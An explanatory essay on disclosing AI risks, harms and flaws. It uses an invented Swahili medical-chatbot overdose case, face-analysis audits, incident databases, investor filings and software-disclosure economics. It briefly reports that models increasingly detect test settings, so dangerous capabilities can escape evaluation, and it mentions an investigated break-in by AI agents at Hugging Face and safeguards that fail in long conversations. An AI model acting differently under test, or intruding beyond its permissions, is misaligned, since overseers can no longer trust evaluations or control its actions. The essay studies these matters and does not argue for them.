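# Should the risks and harms of AI systems be made public? Disclosure, proprietary models and datasets

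## What is there to disclose about an AI system, and to whom?

Disclosing the risks and harms of an AI system means telling people what they do not yet know about it. The company that built the system usually knows the most, including which data went into it, what its safety tests found, and which complaints arrived after launch. Outside researchers and users discover other things by using the product, and governments learn more through their own inspections and tests. The public has an interest in much of this information but sees only some of it. Companies withhold the rest because publishing it could benefit competitors, bring lawsuits, or help someone do damage.

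Arguments about disclosure quickly become confused when one side means, say, a list of injuries and the other means instructions for getting past a safety filter. This section therefore starts by defining the terms.

### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a possible source of damage, a harm is damage that has occurred, and a risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a swimming pool, which is a hazard. If someone who cannot swim drowns in the deep end, that is a harm. The risk depends on circumstances. It is high at a house with toddlers and an open gate, and a fence lowers it without removing the hazard. Engineers outside AI use the words similarly. Electropedia (2013), the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a hazard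 as a potential source of harm.

Hazard and risk differ widely for AI because one system is used in so many settings. A language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, may produce fluent falsehoods. Derczynski and colleagues say this may be a high risk when a user wants political information and a low one when the user is writing fiction. So a company could publish a complete and honest list of its model's hazards and still leave readers unable to judge the risk, because they would also need to know who uses the model, how often and for what.

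### Incidents, flaws, test results and documentation

The example used from here on is invented. A company sells a medical chatbot that answers in thirty languages. Its advice is sound in English, but in Swahili it sometimes tells parents to give a small child the adult dose of a painkiller. A pharmacist in Mombasa notices the error.

The pharmacist has found a flaw, meaning any behaviour or property of an AI system that causes or could cause undesirable effects, with or without an attacker. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can deliberately exploit to cause damage. The Swahili doses are not a vulnerability, because they appear without an attack. If a stranger could plant a sentence on a web page that made the chatbot recommend overdoses to other users, that would be a vulnerability.

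Researchers define an AI "flaw" in different ways. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, treats "flaw" as the broadest term. It gives "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same core definition, but safety engineers use the first word and security professionals the second. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope, so what counts as a flaw depends heavily on what the developer wrote down beforehand.

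One bad answer is weak evidence of a flaw, because everyone expects these systems to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, for which a report of one missed email is nearly useless but a description of an easy way to evade it is useful. They also accept that some errors are so bad that a single case is enough evidence of a flaw, and a large overdose for an infant is presumably one of them.

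An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. This covers both a Swahili-speaking child swallowing the adult dose and a grandmother stopping the spoon in time. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses a narrower definition. Its *Name it to tame it* reserves "AI incident" for events that cause actual harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm an "AI hazard". Under the OECD's definition, a company could report no incidents for a month in which three children nearly swallowed the adult dose.

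An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. If the company asks the chatbot the same 500 dosing questions in every language and counts the errors, that is an evaluation, and its results are information whether they are good or bad. Companies often publish a selection of these results in a system card, the report that accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Good results need careful reading, because *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

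Researchers have run evaluations quite close to the invented one and found milder problems. Alkhanishvili, Gogilashvili and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline Concordance of Antibiotic Recommendations From Large Language Models in Dentistry*, put 20 dental cases to three free chatbots in English and in Georgian. In the first round, the advice fully matched the guidelines in 57 of 60 English answers and 46 of 60 Georgian ones. The gap was wider for doses, with 26 of 27 right in English and 16 of 27 in Georgian, but the raters automatically marked the dose wrong whenever the drug was wrong, so most of that gap may come from the choice of drug. No answer in that round met the study's criteria for a safety-critical error. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, on patients with diabetes, found content that was harmful or contradicted guidelines in 19 of 138 Arabic answers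 and 11 of 138 English ones, though language had no statistically significant effect on the overall scores. Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026), in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, scored October 2024 chatbots up to 4.8% higher in English than in German. An evaluation could therefore realistically find a language gap in medical advice, though none of these studies found a chatbot that routinely overdoses children in one language.

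Documentation describes how a model was made and what its maker intends it for. It has short standard formats: model cards for models, datasheets for datasets, and risk cards, which each describe one risk without tying it to one model. In the Swahili case, useful documentation would state how much Swahili medical text the company trained the model on and whether people or machines had translated it. Those details might explain the error, but they are also what a competitor would most like to read.

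### Who could receive the information

From the narrowest circle to the widest, the possible recipients are:

1. the developer, which can change the system;
2. a third-party evaluator, meaning an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims, working under a confidentiality agreement;
3. a government body, such as a medicines regulator;
4. other developers, whose systems may have the same flaw;
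5. affected people, both those who used the system and those on whom somebody acted using its output;
6. the general public, which includes journalists, researchers and future customers.

Information doesn't have to reach the parties on this list in order. A user who finds a problem can post a screenshot the same day, and the developer may learn of it at the same time as everyone else.

Proposals differ in how much of the list they cover. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out a scheme for the most capable models that sorts information by recipient. Details of training and deployment would go to government alone. Safety test results, incidents (including near misses) and safeguards would go to government, independent experts and developers that contribute their own reports. Affected people and the general public are not among the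 recipients. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, itself a developer, and the scheme is most careful where commercial secrets are at stake.

### What an outsider can check without asking

How much the pharmacist can learn without the company's help depends on what the company has released. A model's core is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. The owner of a proprietary model or dataset controls access to it and does not release the weights or the data. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and a fully open model also comes with its training data and code. Bengio and colleagues divide this range more finely, into seven levels, starting with models that users cannot access at all. They add that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers did not release the training data and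 code.

The pharmacist can type questions into a proprietary chatbot and save the answers, which is enough to prove that the wrong dose occurs. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail why further conclusions are less certain. The company may change the model without saying so. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to recognise prime numbers in March 2023 and again in June, the scores of the two versions differed by as much as 60%. The product also contains parts that users cannot see, such as hidden instructions, filters and web search, so the error may not come from the language model at all. The pharmacist cannot find out how confident the model was, because most hosted products show only the text and not the probability that the model assigned to each possible continuation. The chatbot's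 own statement of how sure it is isn't guaranteed to reflect those probabilities.

Open weights remove most of these obstacles. The pharmacist, or more likely a university group with the right computers, can keep one fixed copy, run it without the surrounding filters and read off the probability of each candidate dose. They still cannot see the training data, so they have to guess at the cause and cannot be sure whether the data included the test questions, which would inflate the model's scores. Open weights also make repairs harder. A company that hosts its model can correct it for everyone at once, but Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update.

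A fully open model would let the group search the training data for Swahili dosing advice. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a recent family of such models, lists every training dataset for download with its version and licence. Its developers also released copies of the models from intermediate stages of training. Users must accept a usage policy before downloading the finished models. Even this much disclosure does not prove that the published recipe produced the published model, because training involves small random variations and a second run will not give identical weights. *OPEN-1B* (2026) introduces a model intended to make this verifiable, with a training record in which anyone can check every operation on every piece of data.

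### The Swahili doses, recipient by recipient

Suppose the chatbot is proprietary and the pharmacist writes only to the company, which is the party that can stop the wrong doses. Its engineers can reproduce the error and retrain the model, or switch off dosing answers in Swahili the same afternoon. This takes some engineering time, and the report leaves a written record that the company knew. But the pharmacist cannot confirm the repair, because, as Cattell and colleagues observe, users of hosted models do not see version changes and cannot reproduce the original problem after a fix. Writing only to the company also leaves the parents who received a wrong dose last week uninformed.

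A third-party evaluator could run the dosing questions in all thirty languages and, with access to older versions, work out when the error began and whether the fix holds. The company has to spend staff time on this and show outsiders unpublished material. Its contract with the evaluator keeps the findings confidential. This confidentiality is the attraction for the company, but it also prevents the evaluator from warning anybody.

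Unlike the evaluator, a medicines regulator may have the power to demand the complaint records, compare them with hospital data on poisonings, and order the company to withdraw the feature. This depends on the regulator being capable, and Kolt and colleagues call for secure handling of information, technical competence, legal authority and independence. An office with no engineer and no Swahili speaker would probably file the report without acting on it. The company now also faces legal penalties and liability. It could avoid having to report bad results in Swahili by not testing in Swahili, and Kolt and colleagues warn of this kind of perverse effect, in which a duty to hand over test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

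Other developers could check their own chatbots for the same mistake, which is likely to be there if they all trained on the same small supply of Swahili medical text. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share the flaw reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The company worries that a rival's sales staff will use the news. Kolt and colleagues suggest describing only the error, without details of how the model was built, and reporting anonymously. The company could do both, but anonymity would not help much if only one firm sells a medical chatbot in Swahili.

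Telling the affected people is the first step that lets a parent check a dose already given, call a doctor or claim compensation. The company then faces refunds and lawsuits, and quite possibly loses the Swahili market. It can write to registered users, but not to the child who took the painkiller or the neighbour who got the advice second-hand, because neither had an account. Reaching them may take a public announcement.

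Once the general public knows, hospitals can reconsider their purchases, researchers can try the other twenty-eight languages, and journalists can ask why nobody tested Swahili before launch. Outsiders can also check whether the pharmacist was right. This matters because a mistaken report that circulates widely damages trust in a system that works. The company's reputation suffers everywhere, including among English speakers, for whom the product was fine. It may suffer more than the reputation of a competitor that has the same flaw but never looked for it. For this reason, developers hesitate to disclose alone, and Kolt and colleagues want them to commit jointly, in advance, to disclosing.

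The timing and detail of a disclosure can greatly change its drawbacks. Under coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security, the finder tells the developer about a flaw first and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. The delay keeps a vulnerability from attackers while engineers work on it. In the case of the Swahili doses there is no attacker, and parents go on following the advice until they are warned, so a short deadline or an immediate warning makes more sense. Redaction, which means removing passages from a document before publication, limits the detail. The company could publish the error rate and the affected language but remove the names of its data suppliers, which parents don't need. If it removed the language, the document would be of no use to them.

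People disagree about what companies, researchers and governments should release about AI systems, in what detail, to whom and when. Few would object to telling a company about a problem with its own system, or want the company to publish its users' medical questions.

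## Does making AI harms and flaws public make systems safer?

Most arguments for publication are practical. Supporters argue that companies fix their systems sooner when everyone can see what is wrong with them, and that other companies avoid the same mistake. Some also argue that people have a right to know about the risks they bear, even if nothing improves. The practical claim can be tested, and the best-known test involves software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph.

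### Two audits of face analysis

In spring 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ all sold other businesses software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph of their face. None of the three companies included accuracy figures for the standard tests in its documentation, or said what training data it had used. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested the products from outside the companies. Existing collections of test photographs were of little use because roughly 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin, so the researchers built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers then split into lighter and darker.

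Across all the portraits, the three products were right 88% to 94% of the time, but their error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The same pattern appeared in the South African portraits alone, so differences in photograph quality between countries can't fully explain it.

The researchers sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed, and told them when it would come out. The New York Times covered the study on 9 February 2018, and the published version named all three. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing*, using the same portraits, which they had not yet shared with any company. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out.

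| Company | In the first audit? | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, 2018 | Error, all faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | no test | 22.5% | no test | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | no test | 31.4% | no test | 8.7% |

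All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and error rates fell most for the groups that the old versions had served worst. They fell by 12 to 14 percentage points for people with darker skin and by 0.5 to 3.9 points for people with lighter skin. For women they fell by 9.7 to 18.7 points, and for men by 0.2 to 5.2 points. The rates for lighter-skinned men barely changed because they were already close to zero. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate at every company.

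The results show that the companies could have closed most of the gap earlier if they had looked for it, but not that naming them caused the improvement. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so those two may have improved just as fast as the named companies, from a worse start. The publicity had also reached Kairos, which responded publicly to the first audit. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence that naming them led to the improvement.

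Even so, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from publicity. The named companies also received a private warning with a publication date, and IBM already had results from an updated version of its system when the study came out. The prospect of publication may matter as much as publication itself. That would support coordinated disclosure, which relies on this kind of deadline.

A common objection is that publicity rewards a company for fixing whatever the critics measured. Here the companies did improve gender classification, but the fix was narrow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Such errors can get someone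 arrested, and they persisted in the industry after the repairs to gender classification. The repairs also raised a consent problem, because IBM assembled a new training set from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

### Collecting incidents so that others can learn

An audit starts with a researcher who already suspects a problem, so it can miss failures that nobody suspected. Incident databases are meant to catch those failures, so that a developer in one country can avoid repeating a mistake made in another.

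Volunteers and staff submit news reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review them. The database accepts alleged harms and near misses. At the end of July 2026, its latest entry was number 1618, and 148 entries had been added since the start of May (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The new entries include a robotaxi that drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and a wrongful arrest in Maryland after a facial recognition match.

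The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is mostly automatic and much larger, with about 19,660 entries in early December 2026. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. An AI system then summarizes the event and classifies it as an incident or a hazard. The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, collects flaws in models and datasets, rather than events, and includes the evidence for each flaw.

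None of these collections measures how often AI causes harm. In the first days of December 2026, the OECD monitor carried two entries for one fall in the price of Bitcoin, which investors had sold for fear that AI would break its encryption. Another entry was a speech by the head of the British intelligence service MI6. These are "hazards" in the OECD's sense, but anyone who reads 19,660 as a number of injuries will be badly wrong. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened the monitor's entries for actual harm and merged the duplicates, which left 6,129 incidents from 2016 to early September 2026. They took another 2,872 from two collections with human editors, the AI Incident Database and a similar repository called AIAAIC.

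Human editors also distort the picture. The summer 2026 batch of the AI Incident Database contains a cluster of fake political videos from Kosovo. Atherton, who compiled the batch, explains that reports about the country's election led to a deliberate search of older local coverage, so the cluster doesn't show a sudden rise in AI harm there. Trends over time have a similar problem because they track press attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and follows each theme's share of the coverage, so a share can fall because journalists have turned to other topics.

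The larger gap in the databases is harms that no newspaper reports. Suppose a child in Mombasa falls ill after taking the dose that the hypothetical medical chatbot recommended, and the hospital records a painkiller overdose. No database will include the case unless a parent mentions the chatbot, a doctor thinks it worth noting and a reporter writes about it. Even then, the case is more likely to be included if the report is in English.

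The founders of the AI Incident Database modelled it on aviation, where accident rates have fallen over decades and many people give shared records much of the credit. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that AI incidents are rarely investigated as plane crashes are. After an airliner crash in the United States, specialists from the National Transportation Safety Board examine the wreckage and publish a detailed account, whereas the record of a chatbot failure is usually a handful of news stories by writers who never saw the system. One exception was the first killing of a pedestrian by a self-driving car. Transport investigators published their findings, and a researcher used the public record to identify 24 distinct sources of risk, ranging from the technology to the organisation and its culture. Most AI incidents have too little on public record for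 that kind of analysis.

Aviation also has a second system that, unlike a public audit, conceals who made the mistake. Since 1976 the US space agency NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report their own mistakes and near misses, and NASA staff remove anything that identifies them. If a violation was unintentional and the person reported it within ten days, the regulator generally waives the penalty, such as a licence suspension. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA publishes the anonymous reports in a searchable database and discusses them in a newsletter so that others can learn from the mistakes.

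The AI Incident Database does the opposite. It names the company and gets its information from journalists, not from the engineers who know what went wrong. Naming a company gives it a reason to act, as the face analysis audits suggest, but insiders have more reason to talk when reports are anonymous. Aviation can keep reports anonymous because it also has investigators whom airlines cannot turn away after a crash, and a regulator that can ground aircraft. Without similar powers behind it, an anonymous scheme for AI might produce good lessons that no company was under pressure to apply.

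### What companies did after the news came out

In 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database began to record official responses from the companies involved, hoping for inside details that news reports lack. Richards and colleagues reviewed them in March 2025. The editors had labelled 163 reports as responses, covering 48 of the 962 incidents. About 97% of these reports did not fit the database's own definition of a response. They described what victims, parents or legislators had done, or quoted a remark that a journalist had got from a spokesperson, who often blamed someone else.

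Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had offered unprompted. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. Another came from the maker of a security robot that had run into a toddler in a shopping centre. In these statements the companies promised to learn and improve, but did not say what they had learned or what they would do differently. So the database contains few lessons from developers and deployers, who are best placed to provide them.

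*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) covers far more cases in less depth. The researchers took 9,705 entries from three incident collections, with one news article for each, and had a language model list every action that somebody took after the event. The model found at least one action in about 71% of the articles. The actions included lawsuits, fines, withdrawn features, compensation and apologies. Outright denial or refusal to act was rare, accounting for 288 of roughly 24,000 labels.

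The data support only tentative conclusions. Popchanovska and colleagues stress that they recorded what the press reported, without checking whether anyone carried out the action or whether it reduced harm, so an announced fix counts the same as a completed one. The data also undercount fixes, because the press is more likely to report a court case than an engineer quietly retraining a model. And since they used only the first article linked to each entry, they will have missed many later fixes and denials.

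Company filings offer the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, must tell investors about their important risks and face liability for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies with AI incidents on record. They sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 kinds of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare what the company had told investors before the incident with what it told them next.

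In 845 of those cases the company had warned about that kind of risk beforehand and still did so afterwards. What happened to the wording is quite revealing:

- in 45% of them the company left the passage exactly as it was;
- in 44% it changed the text without adding anything about the risk in question;
- in 8% it said more about the risk but nothing that pointed to the incident;
- in just under 3% it named the technology, product or harm involved, as Tesla did in July 2022, when it mentioned its Full Self-Driving feature after a fatal crash;
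- in about 1% it reported the incident itself.

Where a company had not warned of the risk beforehand, it began to do so after the incident in only 9% of cases.

A company can fix a product without changing the risk section of its filings. Cruise, a self-driving car company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to regulators, courts and the press, not to the companies' own disclosures. This partly supports publicity, since the press is one of the causes, but it also suggests that publicity works best when it reaches people with power over the company.

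Documenting a risk does not remove it, and can even become a substitute for dealing with it. Companies' statements about their cyber risks used to be a fair guide to which of them would later suffer a breach. That link weakened after the SEC issued guidance on the subject in 2011 and companies began to include such statements whether or not they were especially exposed. Companies may have a commercial reason to include generic statements. According to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk.

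Mining is the more hopeful precedent. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But investors can compare a mine's safety numbers from one year to the next, which they can't do with a general warning such as "Our AI may produce inaccurate output."

None of these three AI studies measured whether fewer people were harmed. The evidence that publicity makes AI systems safer therefore still comes largely from face analysis, where researchers measured the same flaw twice.

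### Evidence that outsiders can check

There is no agreed way to measure some of the risks that worry AI researchers most, unlike errors in gender classification, where each photograph had a right answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, discusses one of these, the risk that people lose control of advanced AI systems. Cotra works at METR, which investigates such risks inside AI companies, but wrote in a personal capacity in September 2026. Several AI systems had recently misbehaved, and there was much talk of having outsiders verify the companies' safety claims.

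Cotra argues that there isn't yet much to verify, because the companies' claims are too general for anyone to confirm or refute. They publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has only taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks the field first needs far more concrete evidence, and that whoever produces it should publish as much as possible of the material behind their conclusions. Cotra calls this "evidence transparency". Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could examine the evidence and form their own judgement instead of relying on the investigators'.

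The first benefit Cotra claims is that companies would learn from each other. Competitors find it legally and socially awkward to exchange details in private, so their researchers read each other's published papers and system cards, which rarely give enough detail to copy a method. A confidential exchange between companies would expose less, but Cotra says people have tried this and found it very difficult. A harder problem is that a company may want to protect the same details a rival needs to copy its safety method. The benefit is probably greatest for methods that give nobody a commercial advantage, such as ways of monitoring a model for misbehaviour.

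Publication would also let outside scientists help set safety standards. They now know too little about what happens inside the companies to contribute much. Cotra thinks their incentives matter as much as their expertise. A catastrophe would hurt them like everyone else, and they stand to gain much less from fast development, so they would probably accept a slower pace in return for more safety. But when METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, it published an appendix on its methods and withheld its prompts and code. An outside scientist could judge whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence it showed, but could not rerun the analysis. Cotra concedes this limit and the need for redactions.

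Finally, published evidence would let others check the evaluators' work. If an investigator publishes only a one-line verdict, outsiders can't tell whether the investigation was rigorous or lenient, and a company can choose a lenient investigator. The face analysis audits provide a small example of such checking. IBM announced that its updated software had an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the *Gender Shades* test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. They could trace the difference because they could see that IBM had counted only the answers for which the software was at least 99% confident.

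Cotra gives reasons to expect these benefits but doesn't measure them, and METR itself produces such reports. Still, the proposal would expose METR's own work to criticism, which counts somewhat in its favour. The proposal also avoids the main weakness of the incident databases, because investigators with access don't have to wait for a journalist to notice a problem.

### The people who bear the risk

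The points above concern publication as a way to improve systems. People exposed to a system have a more direct claim to know about its flaws. A better version of the medical chatbot doesn't help a parent who has already given the wrong dose and doesn't know it.

Disclosure to investors is one of the few kinds that the law already makes public, but it is a poor way to make AI systems safer. The test for a filing is financial materiality, which means a company must disclose what a reasonable investor would think important. Under the alternative, impact materiality, a company also discloses risks to the people it affects, even if those risks never cost it anything. Defenders of the financial test argue that both tests eventually lead to the same disclosures, because a company that hurts people ends up paying in fines, lawsuits or lost customers.

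Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks companies disclosed in their filings and found that the two matched only in part. For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that kind of risk either before or after. Companies disclosed the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the supply of reliable news. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, which matched a risk in the filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, and no filing contained a matching risk.

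Disclosure has grown quickly since ChatGPT's release. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For harms to society, however, it was 99% before 2024 and has been 96% since. The likely reason for the difference is that a student or a customer can complain, sue or leave, while nobody in particular can sue over a weakened press. These figures probably overstate how much companies disclose, because even a vague sentence about the right kind of risk counted as a match. They also exclude most incidents, since 6,771 of the 9,001 involved no company registered with the SEC.

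Sceptics of a right to know can reply that information does little for people who can't avoid the system. A notice about a camera's error rates, for example, doesn't help someone who has to walk past it. Richards and colleagues sorted the victims in the AI Incident Database by how they came into contact with the system. The largest group, present in 39% of incidents, was the public, meaning people harmed while doing things they couldn't reasonably avoid, such as walking down a street, crossing a border or visiting a hospital.

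Such people can object. Detroit police changed their rules for facial recognition after three false arrests and one successful lawsuit. In Westfield, New Jersey, parents organised after students passed around AI-generated nude images of girls at the high school. Nobody knew who had made the software or the images, so the parents had no company to put pressure on. But the school, the police and the local council responded to them, and legislators took up the issue.

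But people can't object to an AI system's decision if they don't know that one was involved. In summer 2026, the AI Incident Database added an entry on Eightfold AI, a company whose hiring tools allegedly scored job applicants for employers in secret. Applicants who don't know that they were scored have no reason to ask whether the score was wrong.

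## When does publishing a flaw do more harm than good?

The errors that the face analysis audits found were safe to publish, because a criminal can do very little with the knowledge that a product misclassifies darker-skinned women. Publishing a vulnerability is riskier, because the announcement that warns users also reaches people who want to exploit it, and they may do so before engineers can fix it. Whether publication does more harm than good depends mostly on how likely attackers were to learn of the flaw anyway and how quickly anyone can fix it.

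### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Correcting lies and errors reduces the damage they do, but correction can't help with an information hazard because the information is already accurate. Bostrom thinks people easily overlook such hazards, partly because they are subtler than physical threats.

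Bostrom's typology separates several ways information can be dangerous. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is enough, even without details, to start someone working on it. An attention hazard arises when people draw attention to something already known. For example, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote in a 1999 memo that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them.

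For AI flaws, this is roughly the difference between publishing how to exploit a flaw and publishing that it exists. Suppose a company announces that its chatbot's safeguards sometimes fail in long conversations. Customers can then limit the length of conversations, and regulators can ask questions. Neither group needs a transcript that reliably defeats the safeguards, which an attacker could copy. The company's engineers do need it, and so does an outside researcher checking whether the repair works.

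Even announcing only that a flaw exists carries risk, because attackers learn that there is something to find and usually where to look. The protection from withholding details depends on how hard they are to work out, and AI models are making this easier.

### What happened when researchers published software flaws

People in computer security had this argument long before chatbots. Some wanted researchers to publish every vulnerability immediately, both to help users protect themselves and to embarrass slow companies into acting. Others wanted them to publish little or nothing.

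*Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) found that both sides were partly right. Software vendors responded quickly to instant disclosure, but disclosure also increased the frequency of attacks, which then declined over time. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by several of the same researchers, measured the vendors' response. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones.

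Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang studied how disclosure affects attacks in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), using records from decoy computers that researchers expose to the internet to log attacks. On average, vulnerabilities with a published patch attracted more attacks than secret ones or published ones without a patch. When the patch was the first public sign of the flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. They probably jumped because a patch shows attackers what was wrong, and many users install it late. If the flaw was already public, the patch reduced attacks. So a company can't fix widely distributed software without disclosing something about the flaw, and the fix protects only the people who install it.

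Vendors also have a reason to patch slowly, since their customers bear most of the damage from an attack. Arora, Telang and Hao Xu modeled this mathematically in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, the vendor typically releases its patch later than would be best for society, and a public body can reduce the total damage by shortening the time it keeps the flaw confidential. This is the economic argument for coordinated disclosure with a deadline.

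### Why AI may be different

All of this work concerns ordinary software, where a vendor can usually write a patch and send it to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers adopted conclusions from the software debate without checking that the same conditions hold. They judge publication in any field by whether it helps attackers or defenders more. It helps attackers little if they would have discovered the same thing independently, and it helps defenders a lot if an adequate defence is possible. Disclosing software vulnerabilities often favours defenders, but Shevlane and Dafoe say that nobody can assume the same of AI research.

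Their argument is about publishing AI research in general, including new techniques that people could misuse, so it applies to some AI flaws better than others. It doesn't apply well to a faulty filter on a hosted chatbot, because the company can fix the filter for every user faster than most software patches reach people. A weakness that comes from the model's training is a better fit, since engineers may block one way of triggering it and leave many similar ones open.

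Flaws are even harder to fix in two other cases. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't make them replace it. And if the weakness is in people, as when a cloned voice persuades someone to transfer money, there may be no patch. Banks can change their procedures and families can agree on passwords, but this takes years and never reaches everyone.

### A simple model

A small calculation shows how these considerations interact. It is purely illustrative, and the numbers are invented.

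Let A be the harm per day once attackers know about a flaw, r the chance that they know about it without publication, and t the number of days until someone fixes it. If the finder publishes at once, attackers know about the flaw and the expected harm is A × t. If everyone keeps quiet, the expected harm is r × A × t, but t is longer because the company is under no pressure to fix it. Suppose a fix takes 10 days with publicity, 100 days without it, and 30 days if the finder notifies the company privately with a deadline and the details stay private until the fix is ready.

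| What the finder does | Days until the fix | Expected harm if r = 0.05 | Expected harm if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 10 | 10A | 10A |
| Tells only the company, with no deadline | 100 | 5A | 30A |
| Tells the company and sets a deadline | 30 | 1.5A | 9A |

If there is a 5% chance that attackers already know about the flaw, permanent secrecy does half as much harm as immediate publication. At 30% it does three times as much, and at 10% the two do equal harm. Private notice with a deadline does the least harm in both columns, but at 30% it does only slightly less than immediate publication, and above one in three it does more. If attackers are already using the flaw, the chance is 100%, and each day of confidentiality allows more damage while the victims go unwarned. Confidentiality has the same effect with the Swahili painkiller doses, which do harm without any attacker.

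The results depend heavily on the assumption that publicity makes the fix ten times faster. The 2010 study of vendors found that a patch was about two and a half times as likely on any given day once a flaw was public. If that chance stays constant over time, publicity would cut the average time to a fix from 100 days to about 40, and immediate publication would do less harm than permanent secrecy only when r was above 0.4. The case for immediate publication therefore requires either that the company respond very quickly to publicity or that attackers will probably find the flaw.

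A deadline also helps only if the company meets it. Suppose the company ignores it, the finder publishes on day 30, and the fix arrives ten days later. The expected harm is then 11.5A at r = 0.05 and 19A at r = 0.3, both worse than publishing on the first day. At r = 0.3, a deadline is the better choice only if fewer than one company in ten misses it. The next section covers how researchers and companies agree on deadlines.

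If a flaw will never be fixed, secrecy does less harm than publication for any r below 1, because publicity can't speed up a repair. For a flaw in released weights, publication causes 365A of harm over one year, while secrecy causes about 18A at r = 0.05 and about 110A at r = 0.3. This example illustrates Shevlane and Dafoe's worry.

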